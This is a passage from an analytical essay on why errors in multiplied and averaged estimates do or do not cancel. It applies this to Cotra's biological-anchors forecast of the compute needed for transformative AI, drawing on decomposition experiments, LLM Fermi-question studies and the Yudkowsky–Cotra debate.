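MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) gives a typical example by estimating US oil imports. The lecturer assumes 3e8 cars that each travel 10,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon, with 40 gallons to a barrel, which gives 3e9 barrels a year for cars. He doubles this to include other uses of oil, then halves it because only some of the oil is imported, so the estimate stays at 3e9. The true figure for 2006 was 3.7e9, so the estimate was off by less than 0.1 OOM. If he had guessed the total directly, his 95% interval would have run from 1e6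 to 1e12 barrels. After splitting the problem into parts, he would have been surprised by an error of more than a factor of ten.

He explains this success with a random-walk model, in which each factor's error is a step up or down. He assumes that when people guess a number far outside their experience, the error in the exponent is proportional to the exponent. Someone trying to guess 10^β is equally likely to say 10^(2β/3) or 10^(4β/3), so the exponent is always off by β/3.

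Suppose the true value is 1e12. A direct guess is either 1e8 or 1e16, which is wrong by 4 OOM. Now split the quantity into 16 equal factors of 10^0.75, or about 5.6 each. The guess for each factor is either 10^0.5 or 10^1, which is wrong by only 0.25 OOM. By the square-root rule, the total spread is 0.25 × √16 = 1 OOM. In general, n equal factors give

total spread = (β/3n) × √n = β/(3√n)

The lecturer generated four random products of this kind and got 10^10.5, 10^13, 10^11.5 and 10^10.5. Two of the four are wrong by 1.5 OOM, so this small sample doesn't match his description of the estimates as mostly within a factor of ten. But the full model does, with 79% of the products within a factor of ten of the truth, counting those off by exactly that factor.

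The square-root rule still applies in this model, so the error in a product of 16 factors is four times the error in one factor. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that splitting the problem into 16 parts makes each error 16 times smaller.

That assumption can't be right in general. It implies that a forecaster could make the error as small as desired by using enough factors. With 10,000 factors, the typical error would be 0.04 OOM, or about 10%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new. The estimated error also depends on the unit. The model gives an error of 3 OOM for a distance of 1e9 metres, but 4 OOM for the same distance in millimetres.

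The MIT assumption describes the adjustments in AI forecasts especially poorly. Under it, Cotra's lifetime penalty of about 3 OOM would have an error of 1 OOM, but she gave it a spread of about 5 OOM. The penalty is a modest number, but hardly anyone has experience relevant to guessing it.

### When more pieces do not help

Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about whether splitting an estimate into more pieces helps. The first argued that it does, because the pieces have roughly independent errors, so the variance of the logarithm shrinks compared with its expected value as the number of pieces grows. The second replied that this comparison is irrelevant to anyone who wants an answer within a factor of ten, since a factor of ten is 1 OOM however large the answer is. The second also pointed out that splitting doesn't make the true answer larger, and concluded that if each piece carries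 a fixed error, a forecaster should use as few pieces as possible. The first agreed and withdrew his claim.

The objection is correct, and it also explains why the textbook advice often works. The error per piece depends on which pieces the forecaster chooses, so splitting helps when it replaces an unfamiliar quantity with familiar ones. For example, most Americans have a better idea of how far a car travels in a year than of how many barrels of oil the country imports.

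*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, a 2021 essay on a physics and mathematics blog, says that splitting an estimate into parts improves on a direct guess exactly when the variances of the errors in the parts add up to less than the variance of the error in the direct guess. The essay suggests checking this in advance by writing down a low and a high guess for each quantity. For the population of Chile, its direct guesses were 1 million and 100 million, a range of 2 OOM. It then split the population into the number of regions (5 to 30, a range of 0.78 OOM) and the average population of a region (500,000 to 5 million, a range of 1 OOM). The squares of the two narrower ranges add up to 1.6, compared with 4 for the direct guess, so splitting looked worthwhile.

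He took the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and got 19 million people, when the true figure was about 18 million. The close match was partly luck. He guessed about 12 regions when there are 16, and about 1.6 million people per region when the average is a little over 1.1 million. These errors are −0.12 and +0.15 OOM, so they almost cancelled. His check addresses the right question, though he called it speculative and it depends on people giving honest ranges.

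Multiplying n equally uncertain pieces does better than a direct guess only if each piece's spread is below the direct guess's spread divided by √n. In the MIT example, 16 pieces do better than a direct guess with an error of 4 OOM if each has a spread below 1 OOM. In the invented compute example, the three adjustments are worth making only if a direct guess at the net adjustment would have a spread of more than 1.87 OOM.

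### Do people estimate better when they split a problem?

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested this on quantities they could look up. They usually measure accuracy with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. An error ratio of 10 means the estimate was 1 OOM too high or too low.

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) describes an early test that randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group answered up to five questions directly, and the other answered sub-questions whose answers the researchers could combine by simple arithmetic. For American tobacco production, for example, the sub-questions covered the population, the share who smoked, how much each smoker used and the share exported. The researchers expected splitting the questions to improve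 accuracy partly because errors in the parts "should tend to compensate for one another", the same defence Alexander imagined for Cotra.

The students who split the problem were counted as doing better in 12 of the 13 comparisons, although one of the 12 was a tie at the reported precision. Splitting hardly mattered for the number of families in the United States, where the median error ratio was already 1.3 or 1.4 without it. It helped much more with tobacco, where the ratio fell from 103 to 2.1, from 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7 in three sets of classes. Overall, 64% of the direct guesses about tobacco were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

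The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had submitted to a radio contest (66.5 million). Splitting reduced the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one set of classes and from 351 to 185 in another. Those are large improvements, but the median split estimate was still wrong by more than 2 OOM. Students could guess fairly well the population of the Philadelphia area and the share of it in high school, but they had very little basis for guessing what share of the pupils took part and how many cards each one wrote. Errors in those two factors were enough to make the product badly wrong.

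*Structuring knowledge retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) compared five levels of help in answering 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ. One group received no help. Other groups listed relevant factors, with or without estimating them, and the group with the most help received a complete set of sub-questions with instructions for combining the answers. Accuracy and agreement between people generally improved as the help became more structured.

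The average combines very different results for different types of question. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) selected six questions from the 1988 data that had large answers (more than seven digits) and on which direct guessers disagreed widely, such as the amount of mail handled by post offices. Splitting these questions reduced the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

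MacGregor and Armstrong had sorted these questions after the results were known, so they also ran a new experiment. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to guess directly or by parts. The last column below gives the change in error in OOM, with a minus sign where guessing by parts reduced the error.

| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split | Change in error (OOM) |
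|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | −0.11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | +0.04 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | +0.98 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | +0.27 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | −1.30 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | +0.15 |
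| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | −0.10 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | −1.70 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | −0.24 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | −0.82 |

Splitting the estimate into parts helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a roughly 20-fold gain on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. The median gain was a factor of 3.4, or about 0.5 OOM. That is still useful, although the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to distinguish from chance.

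Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants into parts made the estimates more spread out. The middle half of the direct guesses covered 1 OOM, while the middle half of the split estimates covered 2.1. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, and the square-root rule predicts a wider spread when the parts are no easier to estimate than the whole. For the wheat question, each part was easier to estimate than the total, and splitting narrowed the range of the middle half from 3.3 to 0.9 OOM.

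Splitting has done less well in other experiments. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, asked people for probability distributions for quantities from an almanac. Some people estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts chosen by the researchers, and others chose their own parts. Splitting made no significant difference to the accuracy of the medians or to how well the distributions matched the truth, but direct guesses tended to be too low and split estimates too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the people in this experiment reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. So finding the parts easier to estimate is not good evidence that a forecaster's product will be more accurate.

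In most of these experiments the researchers also chose the parts, which makes the results less relevant to forecasters, who have to choose their own. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who devised their own sub-questions with 11 who were given ready-made ones. Those who devised their own did worse on both problems, though the difference was not statistically significant. In *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people could learn to construct good sets of sub-questions for checking an estimate, but that a wrong belief about one of the facts could seriously bias the result.

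More recent research suggests that splitting a problem into parts can help groups. In a 2025 study that Stafford discusses in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 group discussions in online chatrooms. Groups that more often broke the problem into parts made smaller errors. In a separate experiment, groups told to do this were more accurate than groups told to combine their members' initial estimates.

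Controlled tests are still fairly scarce, however. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared forecasts built from parts with direct ones. The reviewers added that splitting a forecast can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgements tire people out.

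The compute needed for transformative AI is a very large and unfamiliar number, like the quantities that people estimated better by breaking them into parts. A direct guess at it would probably be terrible. But the experiments mostly used parts like the population of the United States, which people knew roughly and could have looked up. Some parts of a compute forecast, such as the price of a FLOP, are similar, but the effective horizon length and the lifetime penalty are more like the number of postcards per pupil. The experiments support separating out whatever forecasters can measure, but they give no reason to expect the errors in the remaining guesses to cancel.

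### Tests on language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, which can answer the same question hundreds of times. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 models on 529 Fermi questions. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so they were much weaker than the best models of 2026.

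Six of the models answered the questions under two sets of instructions. The first asked for a step-by-step estimate, and the second told the models to break the quantity into factors, estimate each one and combine them. With errors above 5 OOM counted as 5, the average error was 2.53 OOM under the first set and 2.34 under the second, an improvement of 0.20 OOM before rounding. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three weakest models. This is only weak evidence that splitting a quantity into factors helps, because both sets told the models to write their final answer before their reasoning, and the second also told them to keep track of units and powers of ten.

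Fortuna and Bertalanič also ran an experiment that is more relevant to compute forecasts. They had first told a group of five models to think in factors, and each model combined the factors into a final number itself. They then had the models list the factors and used a calculator to multiply them. This removed any arithmetic mistakes, but the error of the models' combined answers rose by 0.54 OOM, and the share of individual answers that were wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%.

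Fortuna and Bertalanič concluded that bad factors were a bigger problem than bad arithmetic, and that a product of several wrong factors is less bounded than a single wrong intuition. The spread of answers to a given question rose from about 2 to 3.3 OOM, which fits this explanation. A model that writes its own final number can give a plausible one even if its factors imply something absurd, whereas a calculator or a forecaster's spreadsheet multiplies whatever factors it is given.

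Giving the models a sheet of reference values along with the calculator raised the error by a further 0.28 OOM. The sheet listed facts such as the world's population, the density of water and the number of seconds in a year. It is not clear why the sheet made the estimates worse, but the square-root rule gives a reason to expect little benefit from it, because these facts were probably not the most uncertain factors.

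The study also partly tests the MIT assumption that errors grow with the exponent. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover typically at around 2 million. For the median model, the fitted trend implies an underestimate of about 2 OOM for a quantity of 1e12. This supports the MIT assumption that errors are larger for numbers far from everyday experience, at least for these 15 models. It doesn't support the assumption that errors are equally likely to go either way, because their direction was predictable. The size of the quantity also explained only a small part of why a model did badly on one question and well on another.

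### Spreads that are too narrow

The square-root rule takes the forecaster's spreads as given, and people usually make them too narrow. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. People who split the problem into parts expected 33% and got 9%, so they were only slightly less overconfident.

Language models have the same problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small commercial models for intervals around their answers to Fermi questions. The models' 99% intervals contained the truth only about 65% of the time, and the share was much the same whether the researchers requested 90% or 99.8% intervals.

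If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, and a 99% interval contains the true value only 65% of the time, the true spread is about 2.8 times the stated one. If a forecaster were this overconfident about all three adjustments in the running example, the true total spread would be about 5.2 OOM instead of 1.87. The 80% interval would then extend 6.6 OOM on either side of 1e26 FLOP, even if the three errors were independent.

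## What keeps the errors from cancelling?

Wider spreads would correct for overconfidence, but the square-root rule also assumes that the errors are unrelated and average zero, and it covers only the factors a forecaster has thought to include. Compute forecasts can violate either assumption or leave out a factor, and the error is then usually larger than the rule predicts.

### Errors that move together

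Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two errors follow each other. It runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). When errors are correlated, the middle term in the squared error no longer averages zero. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, then

total variance = sum of squared spreads + 2ρ × sum of the products of each pair of spreads

The running example has spreads of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 OOM. Their squares add up to 3.5, and their pairwise products (0.75, 0.5 and 1.5) add up to 2.75. A correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 3.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 2.75 = 6.25, so the total spread is 2.5 OOM.

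| Correlation between errors | Total spread | 80% interval, either side | Effect on the date, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 OOM | 1.1 OOM | 3 years |
| 0 | 1.87 OOM | 2.4 OOM | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5 OOM | 3.2 OOM | 8 years |
| 1 | 3 OOM | 3.8 OOM | 10 years |

Correlation between errors widens the total spread more when there are more factors. For ten guesses that are each off by 2x, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors raises the total spread from 0.95 to 2.2 OOM. The chance of landing within a factor of ten of the truth falls from 71% to 35%.

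One person's guesses about AI are likely to be positively correlated because they depend on the same beliefs. For example, a forecaster who underrates AI researchers may overestimate both how much less efficient a model will be than a brain and how much experience it will need. Nobody can measure this correlation from a single forecast, so the correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration.

Errors would cancel better than the square-root rule predicts if they were negatively correlated, but there has to be a specific reason for that, which could be that the forecaster already knows the total. For example, someone who knew how many signals a brain sends per second, but had to guess the number of synapses and how often each one fires, would have to underestimate one if they overestimated the other. Nobody knows the total compute for transformative AI, so the guesses aren't constrained in this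 way.

Errors in two corrections are negatively correlated if a forecaster who underestimates one is more likely to overestimate the other. Cotra had one reason to raise her evolution estimate and another to lower it, but that alone doesn't make the errors negatively correlated. There is also a limit to how much negative correlation can help. Three errors cannot all be opposite to one another. The lowest correlation that every pair can share is −0.5 for three errors and about −0.11 for ten.

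### Bias adds in full

A bias is an average error that isn't zero. Suppose a forecaster makes n guesses, each with a bias of b and a spread of s around that bias. If the errors are otherwise independent, the biases add up to n × b while the spread grows only to s × √n, so

typical total error = √((n × b)² + n × s²)

A bias too small to notice in any one factor can be the largest part of the error in the product. If each guess has a spread of 0.3 OOM and a bias of 0.15 OOM (a factor of 1.4), the typical error of a single guess is 0.34 OOM, compared with 0.30 without the bias. When ten such guesses are multiplied, the bias adds up to 1.5 OOM and the typical error is 1.8 OOM, compared with 0.95 without the bias.

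In the running example, a bias of +0.5 OOM in each adjustment would make the estimate 1.5 OOM too high on average and the forecast date almost four years too late. The forecaster's 80% interval would contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued against the assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) The essay is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and a mostly imaginary cast. One character, Humbali, defends an old estimate that evolution used about 1e43 operations. He argues that any undiscovered error is "just as likely to be in either possible direction", so the forecaster should widen the interval but not change the median.

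Yudkowsky replies that the evolution figure was predictably too high. Researchers look for the method that needs the least compute, and they rarely forget what they have learned, so the compute required by the best known method falls over time. Repeating evolution appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and somebody was likely to find a better method before anyone had enough compute to repeat evolution.

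This is a good argument against using the evolution figure as a median, but a weaker argument that Cotra's date was too late, because her model already assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The date is biased only if progress is faster than that. Yudkowsky also has an imaginary Open Philanthropy point out that he can't easily call an estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. He concedes that there is "some justice to that", but replies that the method provides very little information about timing, and that he expects an earlier date because of his own view of AI.

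When Alexander checked the forecast in 2026, most of the errors he found had pushed it towards a late date. That is some evidence of bias, but not much on its own, since four independent errors would all push in the same direction one time in eight.

### Model size counts twice

Errors can also be linked by the formula itself. In Cotra's formula for training compute, F × H × K × P^0.8, the model's running compute F and its number of parameters P look like separate factors. But she set P by dividing F by about 30. Replacing P with F/30 gives

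training compute = F × H × K × (F/30)^0.8 = (H × K / 30^0.8) × F^1.8

A model that is ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to run for each second of experience, and it needs 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as much experience. Training it therefore takes 10^1.8 ≈ 63 times as much compute. An error of 1 OOM in F becomes an error of 1.8 OOM in training compute, which shifts the forecast date by about four and a half years. If the exponent is 1 rather than 0.8, as later research suggested, the error in training compute becomes 2 OOM.

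Cotra's $200 million estimate for a model that learns new video games quickly shows how much this matters. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. She puts a mouse's brain at about 1e12 FLOP/s, and a model of that size would cost about $13 billion.

The double counting also magnifies the uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith's range extends 2 OOM on either side of 1e15 FLOP/s. In the neural network estimates, this becomes 3.6 OOM, or about nine years, on either side. A forecaster who treated running compute and data as independent would combine 2 and 1.6 OOM by the square-root rule and get only 2.6. In the genome estimate, the parameter count comes from the genome, so an error in F affects the result only once.

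Using an input twice is reasonable because larger models do need more data, but treating the two resulting errors as independent would be a mistake. Cotra's fixed factor of 30 has a different weakness in that it adds no uncertainty for the ratio between F and P. Her own range for that ratio was 0.1 to 1,000, and a 2 OOM error in it would change training compute by 1.6 OOM.

### What Moravec left out

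Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast shows what can happen when a factor is missing altogether. Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 1e13 operations per second, based on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, about two years before he expected. Cotra's estimate is 2 OOM higher, and using it would have moved his predicted date back by only a few years.

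Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends the forecast by saying that even two errors of an order of magnitude in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. That reasonably allows for errors in the two numbers he had, but it doesn't account for the compute needed for training.

A simple comparison shows roughly how much was missing. A computer running at 1e13 operations per second does about 3e20 operations in a year, and Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for training is 14 OOM higher, at 3e34 FLOP. Her faster model, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, accounts for 3 of those OOM, and the length of training for the other 11. Leaving out a factor has the same effect as setting its adjustment to 0 OOM with no uncertainty, so no plausible errors in Moravec's other two figures could have made up for the omission.

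Moravec would have had trouble seeing this in 1988. Yudkowsky points out that AI researchers then typically wrote a program, such as one that searched through chess moves, and ran it. They could train neural networks only a few layers deep, and hardly anyone expected training to take billions of times as much computation as running the finished program. Moravec would still have missed this even if he had been more careful about the retina.

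Moravec's *Mind Children* was also less definite than the usual summary of it. He expected $10 million supercomputers to have the necessary computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match them by 2030. Some readers take this as a forecast of human-level AI between those dates, which looks much better today than a forecast of 2010. If they are right, the extra twenty years partly made up for the missing factor, though he had not estimated that factor.

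Cotra's report corrects this omission, but her own list may also be incomplete. A forecaster can add spread for unknown factors but has no good way to decide how much.

### Choosing adjustments to suit the answer

Errors also stop being independent if a forecaster changes one guess because the final answer looks wrong. Suppose someone expects about 1e26 FLOP, gets 1e29, and then looks for reasons to cut one of the adjustments by 3 OOM. The cut makes the estimate match the expected answer, but the errors cancel only if that answer is right. Better evidence about one factor won't improve the estimate if the forecaster then changes another factor to keep the same answer.

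Platt's law is one reason to suspect that this happens in AI forecasting. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI about thirty years from whenever they are writing. As Alexander noted in the 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, the best-known examples fit only roughly. Moravec's date was 22 years away, as was the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave in 2001. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote "within thirty years" in 1993, but he knew of the law and may have been joking. Cotra's median was 32 years away.

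Larger samples give mixed results. If the law were exact, a graph of predicted dates against the years when people made them would be a straight line, always thirty years ahead. Matthew Barnett drew that line on a set of forecasts collected by AI Impacts, and it looked about right by eye. When he fitted a trend line to the data, the match was poor. It improved after he removed every prediction later than 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. But Barnett called that cut arbitrary, and removing the most distant dates will tend to leave forecasts a few decades away. Alexander concluded that forecast dates have moved back by roughly a year per year if you compare 1960 with the present, but not obviously since 1980.

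Alexander was also nervous that four of Cotra's six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050 despite their very different starting points. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because effective compute grows fast enough that large differences in FLOP become small differences in dates. The short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon estimates differ by about 3.5 OOM, which is only about nine years at two and a half years per OOM.

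Yudkowsky suggested in his dialogue that "tunable" parameters, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had allowed Cotra's model to produce a forecast of thirty years. A commenter on Alexander's 2026 post similarly suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have changed other parameters to keep a reasonable-sounding date, probably without realising it.

This is an unproven hypothesis about what someone would have done. Alexander replied that looking into the history had made him believe it less, because Cotra had based the rate on almost the only relevant study. But Cotra wrote, in a passage Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten post, that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust that study's figure. She chose slower progress, but she said so and invited readers to choose differently. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, only 18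 years away. That counts against a strict version of Platt's law, though the commenter thought she had moved in the same direction as general opinion.

A forecaster can easily reach a chosen date with reasonable-looking numbers. In the 2022 review, Alexander invented a Victorian scientist who expects people to reach space once their ships are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and Alexander took the Moon to be 350,000 metres across, which he knew was about 1 OOM too small. Ships would then have to grow 1,750-fold, which takes 10.8 doublings. At 18 years per doubling, they reach that size in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. The data suggested 15 years per doubling, which would have given 2020, but Alexander rounded up. With the Moon's correct size and 18 years per doubling, the answer would have been about 2112.

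### The wrong quantity

The Victorian scientist's larger mistake is to think the size of ships matters for reaching space. Yudkowsky made the same objection to biological anchors. He argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and they can't learn the other two by measuring a brain.

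Yudkowsky's main analogy is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about either.

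The computation required for AI can be treated as the brain's computation multiplied by an unknown conversion factor. If a forecaster knows nothing about that factor, its spread is so wide that a more accurate figure for the brain doesn't improve the forecast. Cotra's lifetime estimate is fairly close to this case, since its penalty has a spread of about 5 OOM. Yudkowsky also denies that the brain figure is a sensible place to put the median.

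Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, answered the energy analogy in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had first shown insect-like abilities at about the power insects use. He thought computation did meet conditions like these. This is a good answer to the claim that there is no connection at all, but comparisons between AI and animals can rule out only very large errors, so the conversion factor remains uncertain by several OOM.

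Other replies were about the role of compute in past progress. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that the compute used in AI had grown by many OOM while human labour had grown by only a few. On the decompositions he found plausible, hardware accounted for more of the progress than labour did, so he thought forecasters should give hardware the most attention. This supports building a forecast around compute growth, but it doesn't show that a brain is the right target. A forecaster who knows how fast compute is growing can still be wrong about how much is needed.

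Yudkowsky argued against treating better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute a task needs. If that compute halves every two to three years, then someone using only 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. He found this absurd. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the debate, similarly asked whether any amount of scaling would let an old scripted chatbot compete with GPT-3.

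Mark Xu replied that each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, and that the gains shrink quickly beyond it. He thinks new algorithms matter largely because they extend this range, so performance can keep rising as hardware improves. If researchers reliably find such algorithms once the hardware is available, knowledge roughly keeps up with compute, and Yudkowsky's missing graph of knowledge matters less.

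Kosoy thought this could justify using biological anchors as upper bounds, since people would match biology with the same amount of compute, or less if biology's algorithms are inefficient. But she found it suspicious that the relation between compute and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms. A forecaster can also learn only the direction of the error from an upper bound. Charlie Steiner added that better software could conceivably change the hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 OOM, and that software progress is much less predictable than hardware progress.

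Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a much later program. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute (1.7 OOM). With modern hardware instead, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less (more than 3 OOM). But software looked far more important when he considered how to reach the standard of 2015, because the old algorithms could hardly get there with any amount of hardware.

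These figures support both sides. For a task that existing methods can already do, better algorithms may reduce the compute needed by a moderate factor, and a forecaster can put a sensible range on that factor. For a task beyond the reach of existing methods, the reduction may be too large to estimate. Cotra's compute requirement is defined for the methods of 2020, so it makes sense only if those methods could have produced transformative AI with enough compute, which Yudkowsky doubted.

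Progress since then has favoured Cotra on this point. In February 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened, and that performance had mostly kept improving predictably with compute. The biggest change came in about 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering. Alexander didn't think this was large enough to count, though some readers disagreed. So compute turned out to be useful to measure, but this doesn't confirm any particular conversion from brains to AI.

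A narrower version of the objection applies to Cotra's penalty for AI being less efficient than a brain. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), noticed that the penalty relied partly on comparing technologies with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and he argued that they would have given a very similar figure twenty years earlier or later.

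If he is right, the penalty measures how well engineers compete with nature in general, while the model requires a measure of how efficient AI methods were in a particular year. The mistake would also make the forecast date depend on when the calculation was done. Cotra counts algorithmic progress from 2020, at about 0.12 OOM a year. Someone who repeated her calculation in 2030 with the same penalty would count from 2030 and leave out ten years of progress, or 1.2 OOM. The forecast date would then be about three years later, even if nothing unexpected had happened in the meantime.

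## Do high and low anchors offset each other when they are averaged?

Cotra's six estimates of the compute needed run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, and she combined them by giving each one a weight. Averaging rival estimates works differently from multiplying adjustments, so the errors may not cancel in the same way, even though some of the six are probably too high and others too low.

### Rival answers to one question

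Errors in factors that are multiplied together can cancel, because all the factors apply at once. A transformative model, for example, takes some amount of compute to run and also needs a certain amount of experience. By contrast, Cotra's anchors are competing answers to a single question, and at most one of them is right. A model can't need feedback both every 32 seconds on average and only once a year.

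A mixture combines rival distributions. To draw a number from Cotra's mixture, a computer picks an anchor at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then draws a value from that anchor's distribution.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Cotra's short-horizon figure of 1e31 FLOP and her long-horizon figure of 1e38. The average in OOM is 34.5, which is 3.5 OOM too high if the short-horizon figure is right and 3.5 OOM too low if the long-horizon figure is right. Choosing one of the two figures instead would give an error of either zero or 7 OOM.

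Averaging partly cancels errors when the estimates are independent measurements of the same thing. If two such measurements each have a spread of 3.5 OOM, their average has a spread of 3.5/√2 ≈ 2.5 OOM. One reviewer of a draft of Cotra's report thought that the anchors were, in principle, measurements of this kind, and that Cotra should therefore have multiplied their probability distributions together, which favours values that none of the distributions makes very unlikely. The reviewer meant this more as a reason to look for one framework that could reconcile the anchors than as a method to follow.

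Multiplying the distributions can give strange results. Suppose two bell curves are centred on 31 and 38 OOM, each with a spread of 1.5. Their product is a bell curve centred on 34.5 with a spread of only 1.1, even though under each original curve the truth had just a 1% chance of lying that far towards the other. A mixture of the two keeps the peaks separate and has a spread of 3.8 OOM. Some readers of the review objected that horizons of seconds and years are incompatible, so looking for a value that fits both makes no sense. They were right about Cotra's anchors, and a mixture was the better choice.

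### What the weights mean

Each weight is Cotra's probability that an anchor describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution estimate or a lower one would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or a lower one would be, so the evolution anchor gets the 10% difference. She gave the medium-horizon estimate 30%, because she considered it the most likely, and the three lowest estimates 35% between them. That left 15% for the long-horizon estimate, which is her probability that long horizons are necessary. It is much lower than her 80% probability that they would be sufficient.

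The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. Cotra had no way to estimate how much more a model would need in that case. She assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

She called the split between the anchors more debatable than the 90%, and more dependent on intuition. She gave the short-horizon estimate 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She gave the lifetime estimate only 5%, partly because she had already lowered its probability when she cut the probability of affordable amounts of compute.

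### Averaging the medians

Cotra mixed whole distributions, but a rough average of their medians shows how the anchors balance. The calculation below is not hers, though it uses her rounded medians. It leaves out the 10% weight on "none", which has no median. An anchor's pull is its weight times its distance from the medium-horizon estimate.

| Anchor | Weight | Median (OOM) | Distance from medium horizon | Pull (OOM) | Average without this anchor |
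|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 28 | −6.5 | −0.33 | 34.9 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 31 | −3.5 | −0.70 | 35.6 |
| Genome | 10% | 33.5 | −1 | −0.10 | 34.7 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 34.5 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 38 | +3.5 | +0.53 | 33.9 |
| Evolution | 10% | 41 | +6.5 | +0.65 | 33.8 |

Multiplying each median by its weight gives

1.4 + 6.2 + 3.35 + 10.35 + 5.7 + 4.1 = 31.1

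The six weights add up to 0.9, so the average is 31.1/0.9 ≈ 34.6 OOM, or about 4e34 FLOP. This is almost the same as the medium-horizon estimate, because the three anchors below it lower the average by about as much as the two above it raise it.

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not offset each other on their own, because they are equally far from the middle but evolution has twice the weight. The short-horizon estimate accounts for most of the downward shift in the average, and removing it would raise the average by 1 OOM, or about two and a half years. Removing evolution would lower the average by 0.8 OOM, or about two years. Removing both the lifetime and evolution anchors would leave the average at 34.1.

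The balance in the middle says nothing about how far apart the anchors are. Their medians have a spread of about 3.5 OOM around the average, and each anchor has its own uncertainty as well. For a mixture,

total variance = average variance within the anchors + variance between their centres

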